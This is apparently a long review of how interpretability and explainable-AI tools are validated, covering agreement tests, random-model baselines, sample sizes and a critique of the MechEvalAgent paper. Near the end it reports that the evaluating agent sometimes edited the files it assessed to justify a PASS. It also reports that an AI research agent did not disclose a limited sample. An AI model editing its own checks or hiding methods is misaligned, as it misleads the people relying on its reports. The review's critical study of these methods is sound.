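The test stops working when the humans barely agree. Replacing one of three raters with random answers removes the agreement from two of the three pairs, so it cuts alpha by about two thirds. If the human alpha is 0.60, it falls by 0.40, ten times the drop the test allows. If the human alpha is only 0.05, it falls by about 0.03, which is less than the allowed 0.095, so the random answers pass. In simulations, random answers began to pass when the human alpha dropped below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. They also point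 out that no test based on human answers can rule out a bias that the humans and the model share.

#### Use in interpretability

Few of the interpretability studies in the earlier sections collected enough judgements for either test. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The human check on the language-model judge in AgenticInterpBench had two raters and 17 components. A published circuit analysis usually gives one account of each component, so there is no group from which to leave one expert out.

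For cases with a single trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues have a variant that recruits people with less expertise to do the same task and tests whether the model or those people come closer to the expert's answers. For a circuit, researchers could ask several graduate students to describe the components from the same experimental results that an AI agent received. Finding that the agent's descriptions matched the published account more often than the students' did would be more informative than the agent's match rate alone, but the comparison would still depend on the published account being right.

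### A model with nothing to explain

The comparisons so far use people's answers or simple rules. Researchers can also compare a method's explanations before and after replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanations reflect what the model learned, they should change.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this check for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method popular for its crisp images, barely changed when the higher layers were randomised. The guided backpropagation maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a trained model.

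An edge detector's output can overlap well with an expert's outline of an object because the object has edges. Researchers can check for this by calculating agreement for both the trained model and a randomised one. If a method's maps have an average IoU with the experts' marks of 0.55 for the trained model and 0.50 for the randomised one, most of the agreement does not depend on what the model learned.

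#### Feature labels in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on feature labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the normal model and several copies with random weights at each size. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

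They also included a control that should fail, in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector as its starting representation. The vector for "dog" in one sentence was unrelated to the vector for "dog" in the next, so no feature could respond consistently to a word and no label could do better than chance.

The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The results were broadly similar for models of other sizes and when the team trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text. A high average label score on a trained model therefore doesn't show that the labels describe anything the model learned.

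Random networks can have features that are easy to label because these networks still give a word the same starting representation each time it appears. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word, and a label that mentions the word will score well. Heap and colleagues print several examples of features from randomised models, with the texts that activated each one most strongly.

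| Label from the language model (shortened) | Word or fragment that activated the feature |
|---|---|
| Adjectives describing size | "small" |
| Nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs | "tasks" |
| Individuals or entities with authority over something | "Stark" |
| Proper nouns and nouns related to religion or technology | "Christian" |

The labels read like descriptions of abstract concepts, but for each feature, all the printed examples contained the same word or fragment. A label naming that word or fragment would have been more accurate for those examples. These are a few features from a random sample, so they don't show how common the problem is.

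The paper's title shouldn't be taken too literally, for several reasons. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random versions of the smaller Pythia models. They also cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose label scores did separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In a study of chess models, sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be unusual because its meaningful concepts tend to appear rarely, which makes them easy for a sparse autoencoder to separate. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

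A defender of the labels could also say that they are correct. A random network performs a simple computation, passing on the structure of its input, and the labels may describe that computation accurately. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. On this view, the label scores measure what they are meant to measure, but a high score is not evidence that the network has learned something.

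The trained models did have features that the random ones lacked. The team measured how widely each feature's activations spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, and labels generally got worse as the spread increased. Averaging the label scores had hidden this difference. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

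### Simpler methods and weakened versions

Researchers usually compare a new tool's score with those of other methods, and their choice of methods can reverse the conclusion. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, the agent's labels scored higher than the experts', so someone comparing only those two could have concluded that AI now labels features better than researchers do. But Delphi and a simple script both scored slightly higher than the agent, so its added complexity appears to bring no benefit.

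The same thing can happen with saliency methods. On the common-sense questions in ERASER, gradients scored higher than LIME, but neither beat random scores.

A comparator can also be weak because nobody has tried to improve it. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on SummEval, GPT-4o-mini beat none of the human raters when its prompt contained only instructions. When the prompt also contained four rated summaries, which showed the model how the experts used the scale, it beat 77% of the raters on average across repeated samples. If researchers tune the prompts for their own tool and compare it with an older model given only instructions, part of the reported improvement may come from the prompts.

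#### Removing one part

Researchers can also compare a tool with a version of itself that lacks one part but is otherwise the same. The difference in scores shows what the missing part contributed. The trial of HyVE without its testing stage did this, and Haklay and colleagues came close when they compared their agent with the one-shot system. However, this comparison reveals little about whether the whole tool is any good, because a tool can score far above its weakened version and still score below a simple rule.

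In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) weakened sparse autoencoders by replacing parts of them with random numbers. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction inside the model that each feature stands for. Two versions had either a random encoder or a random decoder that stayed fixed during training. In a third, the decoder's directions could move during training, but only a limited distance from their random starting points.

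Heap and colleagues used random transformers to test what the language model's training adds. This team used normally trained Gemma and Llama models, so their check tests what the autoencoder's training adds. All versions of the autoencoder had the same starting values, data and settings, which avoids the problem of an untuned comparator.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
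| Reconstruction of the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a study had reported only that its autoencoder's labels scored 0.90, most readers would have taken this as strong evidence that the autoencoder had found meaningful features. That score supports a much weaker claim when a partly random version scores 0.87. The gap of 0.03 is also hard to interpret because the label scores come from a single run.

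These comparators are stronger than the word "random" suggests. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues single out as matching full training on label scores, the directions could move, provided they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction at that limit can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that was unrelated to its starting point. Two random directions in the smaller Gemma model's activity typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So this version could learn a good deal, and its high scores don't show that the directions are unimportant. The version with a fixed decoder is more restricted, but it still learns when each feature should be active, which is what a label has to describe.

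The team also trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activity, which they generated from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four reconstructed the activity fairly well, explaining about 71% of its variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In an easier version with equally common features, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered just three of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variation. Judged by reconstruction alone, the autoencoders would have seemed about equally good.

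## What can a small controlled study establish?

Few papers on explainable AI, the branch of interpretability research that aims to make models understandable to their users, test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the publication database Scopus and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 of them used terms such as "user interview" or "end-user evaluation" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of those papers and concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people. (A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126, but the paper itself consistently gives 128.)

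The team did not count comparisons with marks or labels that people had made earlier, so a paper reporting only the overlap between heatmaps and radiologists' outlines would have failed the test.

The true share is probably higher, because the search terms left out the common phrase "user study". *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies. But even 607 out of 18,254 would be only about 3%.

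Studies that involve people are often small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the smallest had one. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 82.5% of 206 peer-reviewed papers did not justify their sample size.

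### Sampling error

Suppose a tool agrees with an expert on 24 of 30 cases, or 80%. Another 30 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the observed rate could plausibly be from the rate over all such cases. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain that overall rate.

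For yes-or-no outcomes, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

If a tool agrees with the expert in 24 of 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 63% to 90%. The tool could therefore disagree with the expert on as few as one case in ten or on more than one in three.

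The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly in small samples. If the tool agreed with the expert on all 30 cases, this formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty about the true rate. The Wilson interval would run from 89% to 100%. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 cases. The Wilson interval did well in those simulations and again in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

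Comparing two tools takes more data than measuring one. A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference if one exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from the Cambridge brain-research unit MRC CBU, gives the number of independent judgements needed for each tool.

| True agreement rates | Judgements needed for each tool |
|---|---|
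| 70% and 80% | 295 |
| 60% and 80% | 83 |
| 50% and 80% | 40 |
| 40% and 80% | 24 |

With only 30 judgements for each tool, a study has about a 14% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 80%. A non-significant result would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the tools are equally good.

A significant result can mislead too. With samples this small, the observed difference has to be about 20 percentage points or more to reach significance. If the true difference is 10 points, any study that detects it will report at least roughly double that. Readers who see only the significant studies will overestimate how much better the tool is.

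### Many judgements from few experts

The calculations above assume that every judgement is independent. If 20 experts each judge the same 30 cases, the study has 600 judgements, but they are not independent. Some cases are easier than others, so experts tend to judge the same case alike. After ten experts have agreed with the tool on an obvious fracture, an eleventh expert's agreement adds little information.

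The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs. *m* is the number of judgements per case and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same case:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses the same formula for students taught in the same seminar group, and notes that the correlation is usually between 0 and 0.20, though it varies widely. With 20 judgements per case and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 600 judgements are equivalent to 600 / 4.8 = 125 independent ones. If the tool agreed with the experts 80% of the time, the Wilson interval would be 72% to 86%, compared with 77% to 83% for 600 independent judgements.

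Recruiting more experts can't fully solve the problem. With 30 cases and a correlation of 0.2 between judgements of the same case, even an unlimited number of experts would provide the equivalent of only 150 independent judgements. If all judgements of a case were identical, they would provide only 30. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* similarly explains that measuring more than one patient at a medical practice has no advantage if all its patients are alike.

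An expert's own judgements also resemble one another. For example, a radiologist who thinks heatmaps should be tight will mark down every loose one. Suppose three experts each judge a different set of 200 cases, and the correlation between judgements by the same expert is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 600 judgements carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Adding cases would hardly help, so the researchers would need more experts. When several experts judge the same cases, correlations between judgements by the same expert and between judgements of the same case both reduce the information, but the simple formula accounts for only one of them.

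Researchers can adjust their error bars for clustering, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment was also unreliable in small samples. They recommend Bayesian methods for such data.

### HIVE

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes. They ran 19 controlled studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning.

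The team tested four methods on a model's attempts to identify bird species in photographs. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet matches parts of the photograph with patches from its training images, called prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree. The team chose birds because few participants could recognise the species unaided. It also hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

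In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and tried to pick the correct prediction, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right answer when the model was right | Picked the right answer when the model was wrong |
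|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions with every method. With Grad-CAM, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. When the model was wrong, participants who saw Grad-CAM's heatmaps did no better than chance at identifying the right species.

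The sample was large enough to support some of these findings but not others. Kim and colleagues calculated a score for each participant and compared the average with chance, so they didn't treat one person's many answers as independent evidence. Based on the spread they report, the 95% interval for belief in wrong predictions is about 60% to 74% for Grad-CAM and 44% to 64% for ProtoPNet. Only the Grad-CAM figure is clearly above half. Neither interval accounts for how the results might differ with other photographs.

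Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust a model even when it is wrong. But they had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so participants may have trusted the model simply because they assumed it was usually right. The team left this group out because the species names were hidden, so participants without explanations would have had nothing to judge. The results do show that, even with the explanations, participants failed to recognize most of the model's mistakes.

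The team also scored Grad-CAM's heatmaps with three automatic measures, including the pointing game and intersection over union. How well a heatmap located the object had almost no correlation with how confident participants were in the prediction.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding the strength of each prototype match and for sorting the prototypes by class, which many such models don't do. It also considers detailed ratings of vague concepts unreliable. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after ProtoTree's full tree, with 511 decision points, overwhelmed participants in pilot studies. ProtoTree's low scores therefore apply to a shortened version of its explanations. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so decision trees in general didn't confuse them.

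### Choosing cases and hiding sources

The HIVE results also show how much the choice of cases matters. With Grad-CAM, participants picked the right species 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. With the same method and participants, overall accuracy would be about 67% if 90% of the cases were correct predictions and about 49% if half were.

A random sample shows how a tool performs in ordinary use, but it may contain too few mistakes to show whether explanations reveal them. Researchers can deliberately add cases the model gets wrong and report the results for correct and incorrect predictions separately. Only six of the 51 studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed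 results. In one of the studies with a negative result, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases that researchers had chosen because the model was wrong.

Researchers can also control how correct the explanations are. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four levels of correctness, from 55% to 100%, and had 200 participants use the explanations to predict an AI system's decisions. Participants could not rely on specialist knowledge or visual intuition. A design like this can separate the effect of correct explanations from the effect of having any explanation at all.

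Knowing where an explanation came from may also influence raters. An expert who distrusts AI might look harder for faults in a tool's output, while one who works on the tool might be more forgiving. To prevent this, researchers can blind the raters by mixing the tool's explanations with explanations written by people, putting them all in the same format and hiding their sources. They can then ask raters to guess the sources. If the guesses are much better than chance, something such as length or phrasing has revealed the sources.

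Suh and colleagues found papers in which people chose between the new method's explanation and one with grammatical errors or obvious logical flaws. Hiding the source of each explanation would do little good, because the expected answer is obvious. A better comparison is a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but contains no information about the prediction, such as a heatmap from a different image. If people trust the model just as much with the placebo, their trust doesn't depend on the content of the real explanation. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies they analysed had no placebo explanations.

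### Judging before or after seeing the answer

Experts can agree with a tool because they independently reached the same conclusion or because they followed its advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated these two causes in a study with nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician. The participants estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, in three stages of 65 images each. In the first stage they saw only the image. In the second they also saw a model's estimate, and in the third they saw an explanation as well, consisting of heatmaps and similar-looking training images.

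| | Image only | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |

An estimate counted as agreement if it fell within the age range the model gave, usually about two weeks wide. Clinicians agreed with the model in 35% of cases before seeing its answer and 70% afterwards. A researcher who had run only the second stage could have reported 70% agreement without knowing how much of it came from the model's influence. The clinicians were right to take the advice on average, since the model's error was 9.4 days, but when an agreement rate is meant to validate a tool, the experts should record their judgements before seeing its output so that it can't influence them.

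The participants were also less expert at this task than their job titles suggest. Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age from measurements, and Nicolson and colleagues say that nobody is trained to judge it by eye. Clinicians might defer less to a model on a task they do every day.

#### Order and practice

All ten clinicians went through the stages in the same order, with at least 24 hours between stages. By the third stage they had done the task twice, so practice could account for some of the small improvement after the explanations appeared. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that practice might also explain why some participants became more confident.

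The usual remedy for practice effects is to randomly assign half the participants to start with explanations and the other half to start without them, so that practice benefits both conditions equally. But participants who learn from the explanations what to look for will still know it when the explanations are removed, so the condition without explanations may look better than it should. Using different images in each condition reduces the effect of remembering particular cases, but not the effect of learning a general skill.

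#### The same people or different people

Comparing each person with themselves removes the differences between people, which can be much larger than the effect of an explanation. Nicolson and colleagues published each participant's change in error between the second and third stages. The ten changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse, with an average improvement of 1.4 days. A paired analysis gives a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The paper instead used a test for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing and would give a wider interval, from about 6.6 days better to 3.8 days worse.

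Both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't establish whether explanations help on average. If the true benefit were 1.4 days, detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 80 clinicians who each worked with and without explanations. With separate groups, it would take about 250 clinicians in each.

Using separate groups prevents practice in one condition from carrying over to another. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation. It found that participants better understood and more often trusted counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model's answer to change. The researchers could recruit that many people partly because the participants weren't medical experts, so it is less certain that clinicians would respond the same way.

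Another study in the review had 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans on their own, then with a model's predictions, and then with predictions and heatmaps. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as evidence of a positive effect, but most of that rise came before the surgeons saw any heatmaps, and adding them did not significantly improve accuracy.

### What small studies are good for

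A small study can detect a large effect. Ten clinicians were enough for Nicolson and colleagues to find that the model's estimates reduced errors (p = 0.008), because the average improvement was nearly eight days. Similarly, the SPAR comparison of 27 features could show that the experts' automatic scores were much lower than those of the two AI-based methods, but it couldn't distinguish between the two methods.

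Small studies are also good at exposing failures. If a tool fails on 10% of cases, a random sample of 30 cases has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. Experts can often explain what went wrong, as the dermatologist did with the skin-lesion model. One participant in Nicolson and colleagues' study stopped revealing the model's predictions because the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That person's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. The researchers had expected explanations to increase trust and reliance. One participant can't show how often explanations have the opposite effect, but the comment gives designers a specific problem to fix.

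One sound counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. If a developer says that a method's explanations always let users recognise a wrong prediction, a few clear cases of users being fooled would disprove this, provided that the users understood the task and the predictions really were wrong. HIVE's studies, with 50 participants each, were more than large enough to reject such a claim.

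Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. If 30 randomly chosen cases contain none, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to about 11%. At a rate of 11%, a hospital that used the tool on 10,000 scans a year would have about 1,100 failures. The interval also applies only to cases and users like those in the sample, so 30 clear scans read by specialists would provide little evidence about blurred scans read by trainees.

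## Why are self-reported agreement figures hard to interpret?

An agreement rate depends on choices such as which cases to include, what counts as agreement and who does the judging. The people who build a tool often make all of these choices and then measure the result themselves. Readers can allow for a small sample if a paper gives its size, but these other choices are harder to allow for. A self-reported figure needn't be wrong, but readers can learn little from it unless they know what the choices were.

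Bai and colleagues report that MechEvalAgent, their AI agent for assessing interpretability research, achieves "above 80% agreement with human judges". They publish enough detail about the agent for an outsider to interpret this figure.

### Thirty projects and three raters

The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research projects. In ten, an AI agent tried to replicate published work, such as the analysis of the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, an AI agent investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from research by people. AI agents therefore produced two thirds of the material, in response to prompts the team wrote.

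The checklist has 23 items, each marked PASS or FAIL. Nine concern coherence, including whether the conclusions match the results and whether the main results come with error bars or statistical tests. Eleven concern reproducibility, including whether the code runs and whether a rerun gives results within 5% of the originals. Three concern generalizability, such as whether a finding holds for at least one new example.

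MechEvalAgent assessed every project three times, and an item counted as a FAIL if any run failed it. Human raters independently applied the same checklist, which included rerunning the code. The agent and the raters agreed on 89.3% of judgements about coherence, 80.6% about reproducibility and 81.1% about generalizability. According to the paper's headline counts, MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that the raters found and flagged 51 others.

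Three of the paper's authors did the rating. They were qualified, but they also knew what each checklist item was supposed to mean. Outside researchers with only the written instructions might have interpreted some items differently and might have agreed less. Authors also have an interest in the result, which can affect borderline decisions even when they try to be fair.

Only one person rated each project, so the study has no inter-expert agreement rate to compare these figures with. The agent and the raters agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on whether a block of code was redundant. A second rater could have shown whether the agent judged poorly or the item was too vague.

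### What "always PASS" would have scored

A program that printed PASS for every item, regardless of the research, would disagree with the raters only on the 87 failures they found.

The program's agreement rate depends on the number of judgements, which has to be worked out. Thirty projects and 23 items would give 690, but the four items about following instructions don't apply to the ten human-written repositories, which removes 40. Another item applies only to projects with a demonstration, and the paper's charts show it only for human-written repositories, which removes 20 more. That leaves 630, or slightly fewer if some repositories had no demonstration. If the total is 630, the program agreed with the raters on 543, or about 86%. MechEvalAgent's overall agreement is about 84% when each of its three reported rates is weighted by the number of judgements.

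The appendix gives the average number of failures per project in each dimension. Multiplying by 30 recovers the counts.

| Dimension | Found by raters | Found by MechEvalAgent | Found by both | MechEvalAgent only | Raters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41 | 47 | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| Reproducibility | 42 | 85 | 33 | 52 | 9 |
| Generalizability | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 86 | 137 | 69 | 68 | 17 |
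| Headline counts | 87 | 118 | 67 | 51 | 20 |

These counts can be used to estimate the program's score in each dimension and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The estimates assume that there were 630 judgements and that both sides gave a PASS or FAIL on every applicable item.

| Dimension | Judgements | Reported agreement | "Always PASS" | Estimated kappa for MechEvalAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
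| Coherence | 230 | 89.3% | 82% | 0.75 |
| Reproducibility | 310 | 80.6% | 86% | 0.41 |
| Generalizability | 90 | 81.1% | 97% | 0.22 |
| All | 630 | about 84% | 86% | 0.54 |

MechEvalAgent has a higher raw agreement rate than the program on coherence but a lower one on reproducibility, the dimension for which running the code matters most. The program never finds a failure, so its kappa would be 0 in every row, whereas MechEvalAgent found 33 of the raters' 42 reproducibility failures. For a reviewer who wants to find problems, raw agreement on reproducibility therefore ranks the two in the wrong order. The raters found only three generalizability failures, and MechEvalAgent caught one of them, which is too little data to support a conclusion.

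MechEvalAgent failed 24 of the 30 projects, including all 20 that AI agents produced, for not reporting error bars or statistical tests. If the raters also failed 24, a program that always printed FAIL for that item and PASS for everything else would do even better than the simpler one, agreeing with them on about 90% of coherence judgements and 89% overall. Nobody could have known beforehand which item projects would fail so often, but much of the agreement on coherence could still come from one item that takes little understanding of the research to check.

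### Counts that don't match

The headline counts imply that MechEvalAgent found 118 failures (67 + 51), but the averages per project in the appendix give 137. The appendix's failure rates for individual items add up to 138, so the higher total is probably right under the rule that one failed run is enough to fail an item. The number 51 equals the difference between the appendix totals for the agent and the raters (137 − 86). It may therefore be how many more failures the agent found than the raters did, rather than the number that only the agent found, which would be 68. The headline counts may also have combined the three runs in a different way.

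The 81.1% agreement on generalizability is also hard to interpret. It corresponds to 17 disagreements in 90 judgements, but the counts include only six cases in which one side found a failure and the other didn't. The other 11 probably involve answers of "not applicable". One item applies only when a project proposes a new method, and Bai and colleagues mention that the raters and the agent disagreed about what counts as new. If so, "always PASS" would also lose points whenever a rater answered "not applicable". In the worst case, if raters gave that answer for all 30 projects, its score on generalizability would be 63% instead of 97%.

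The kappas are equally approximate. For coherence, the counts imply 92% agreement instead of the reported 89.3%, and using the reported figure lowers the estimated kappa from 0.75 to about 0.65. None of these discrepancies changes the conclusion that the agent finds most of what the raters find, along with many things they don't, and that its raw agreement is close to that of a program that finds nothing.

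### Why the weakened versions did so badly

Bai and colleagues tested two weakened versions of the agent to show that running the code matters. One read only the final report, and the other could read the whole repository but couldn't run anything.

| Dimension | MechEvalAgent | Report only | No running of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 89.3% | 84.7% | not tested |
| Reproducibility | 80.6% | 26.4% | 57.2% |
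| Generalizability | 81.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% |

The gap of 60 percentage points is weaker evidence for running the code than it looks, because the weakened versions scored low by giving far too many FAILs. The version that couldn't run code failed the three generalizability items 87% to 90% of the time, whereas the raters failed them about 3% of the time. "Always PASS" doesn't run any code either, and it probably beats all three versions on reproducibility.

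Those FAILs were reasonable answers to the questions. An item on generalizability requires that somebody can verify the finding on at least one new example, which an evaluator that can't run code can't do. If it had been instructed to answer PASS whenever it couldn't check, it would have agreed with the raters far more often, with no more information about the research.

The team takes the excess FAILs as a sign that running code makes an evaluator's judgements better calibrated. That may be true, but the size of the gap depends mostly on what the evaluator does when it lacks evidence. It would be more informative to count how many of the raters' failures each version found, and how many it raised that the raters had not. On coherence, which an evaluator can largely assess by reading, the version with only the report was less than five points behind. (The comparison isn't exact, because that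 version skipped the items about following instructions.)

### Agreement as accuracy, disagreement as insight

Bai and colleagues treat a failure found by both MechEvalAgent and a rater as evidence that the agent is accurate, and a failure found only by the agent as an issue that people missed. Either interpretation can be right in a particular case, but if a study applies both throughout, hardly any result could count against the agent.

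An evaluator that marked 20% of the 630 items as failures at random would match about 17 of the raters' 86 failures and produce about 109 "additional issues", twice the headline figure for MechEvalAgent. The number of additional issues therefore means little until somebody checks how many are real. Between 43% and 50% of the failures that MechEvalAgent reported were ones that raters had not flagged, depending on which set of counts is correct.

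Some of the extra issues are real. In one project, an AI agent tried to explain how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it reran the analysis. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the AI agent hadn't disclosed, and the human rater had found nothing wrong. In another project, a rater criticised an AI agent for switching to a different model without justification, but the code made the switch only after the first model failed to load. The reference judgement was wrong, and MechEvalAgent lost a point for correctly disagreeing with it.

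Other issues that only MechEvalAgent found come from disagreements over definitions. The agent failed 19 projects for redundant code, often because they had copied a block to run it on a new input, which the raters generally didn't consider redundant. This item could account for as many as 19 of the 68 failures that only the agent found.

The team also asked the raters to read MechEvalAgent's judgements and score them from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.8 for coherence and 4.7 for the other two dimensions. But the raters scored all of the agent's judgements, and they had already agreed with most of them. If the raters had given a 5 to all 545 undisputed judgements and a neutral 3 to all 85 disputed ones, the average would still have been 4.7.

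Every item averaged at least 4.5, including redundancy, on which the raters had mostly disagreed with the agent. Reading the agent's reasons may have changed their minds, either rightly or because they deferred to a detailed explanation. They also scored only one of the three runs, and that run may have passed an item that another run failed. Separate average scores for the disputed failures would help settle this.

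### The case for the study

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that one expert reviewed each project, that human evaluation covered only the first run, and that a single AI system, Claude Code, did all the automated evaluation. They also note that PASS or FAIL is a crude choice when the evidence is mixed. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to assess to justify a PASS. They argue that the high agreement suggests their findings are reliable despite these limitations. That argument is partly circular, because the limitations are the reason to doubt what the agreement shows.

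Some of their choices lowered the headline figure. If they had counted a failure only when at least two of the three runs found it, agreement would have been 89.4%, a few points above the score for always answering PASS. They report this in the appendix but lead with the lower number. Counting a failure found by any one run gives the agent more chances to find failures, which produces more additional issues but lowers agreement. Leaving out the redundancy item would also have raised agreement on reproducibility to about 85%, but they kept it and explained the problem.

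The best defence of these figures is that readers can check many of the agent's reasons without relying on the raters. MechEvalAgent reported that a notebook in one human-written repository would not run. The rater found the same fault and traced it to missing closing brackets. Anyone who opened the same version of the file could see whether the brackets were there. Readers can't check a radiologist's rating of a heatmap in this way. For a user deciding whether to act on a particular warning, a reason that takes five minutes to confirm is more useful than the overall agreement rate. Checking reasons doesn't help with failures that the agent missed, because it gives no reasons for those.

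### When the definition sets the figure

In the second case, the number depends mainly on what counts as a success. Many researchers believe single neurons are hard to explain because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts than neurons and so packs unrelated concepts together. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence and that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

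The estimate that attracted attention, which thezvi quotes from the essay in *I Can See Everything*, concerns Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. News coverage contrasted this with OpenAI's 2023 neuron-labelling project, which Cammarata also worked on. That project judged only about 2% of neurons readable, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

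The two percentages come from different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, on GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. The earlier figure for that model was 1.7%. Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is a minor concern, since the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 74%.

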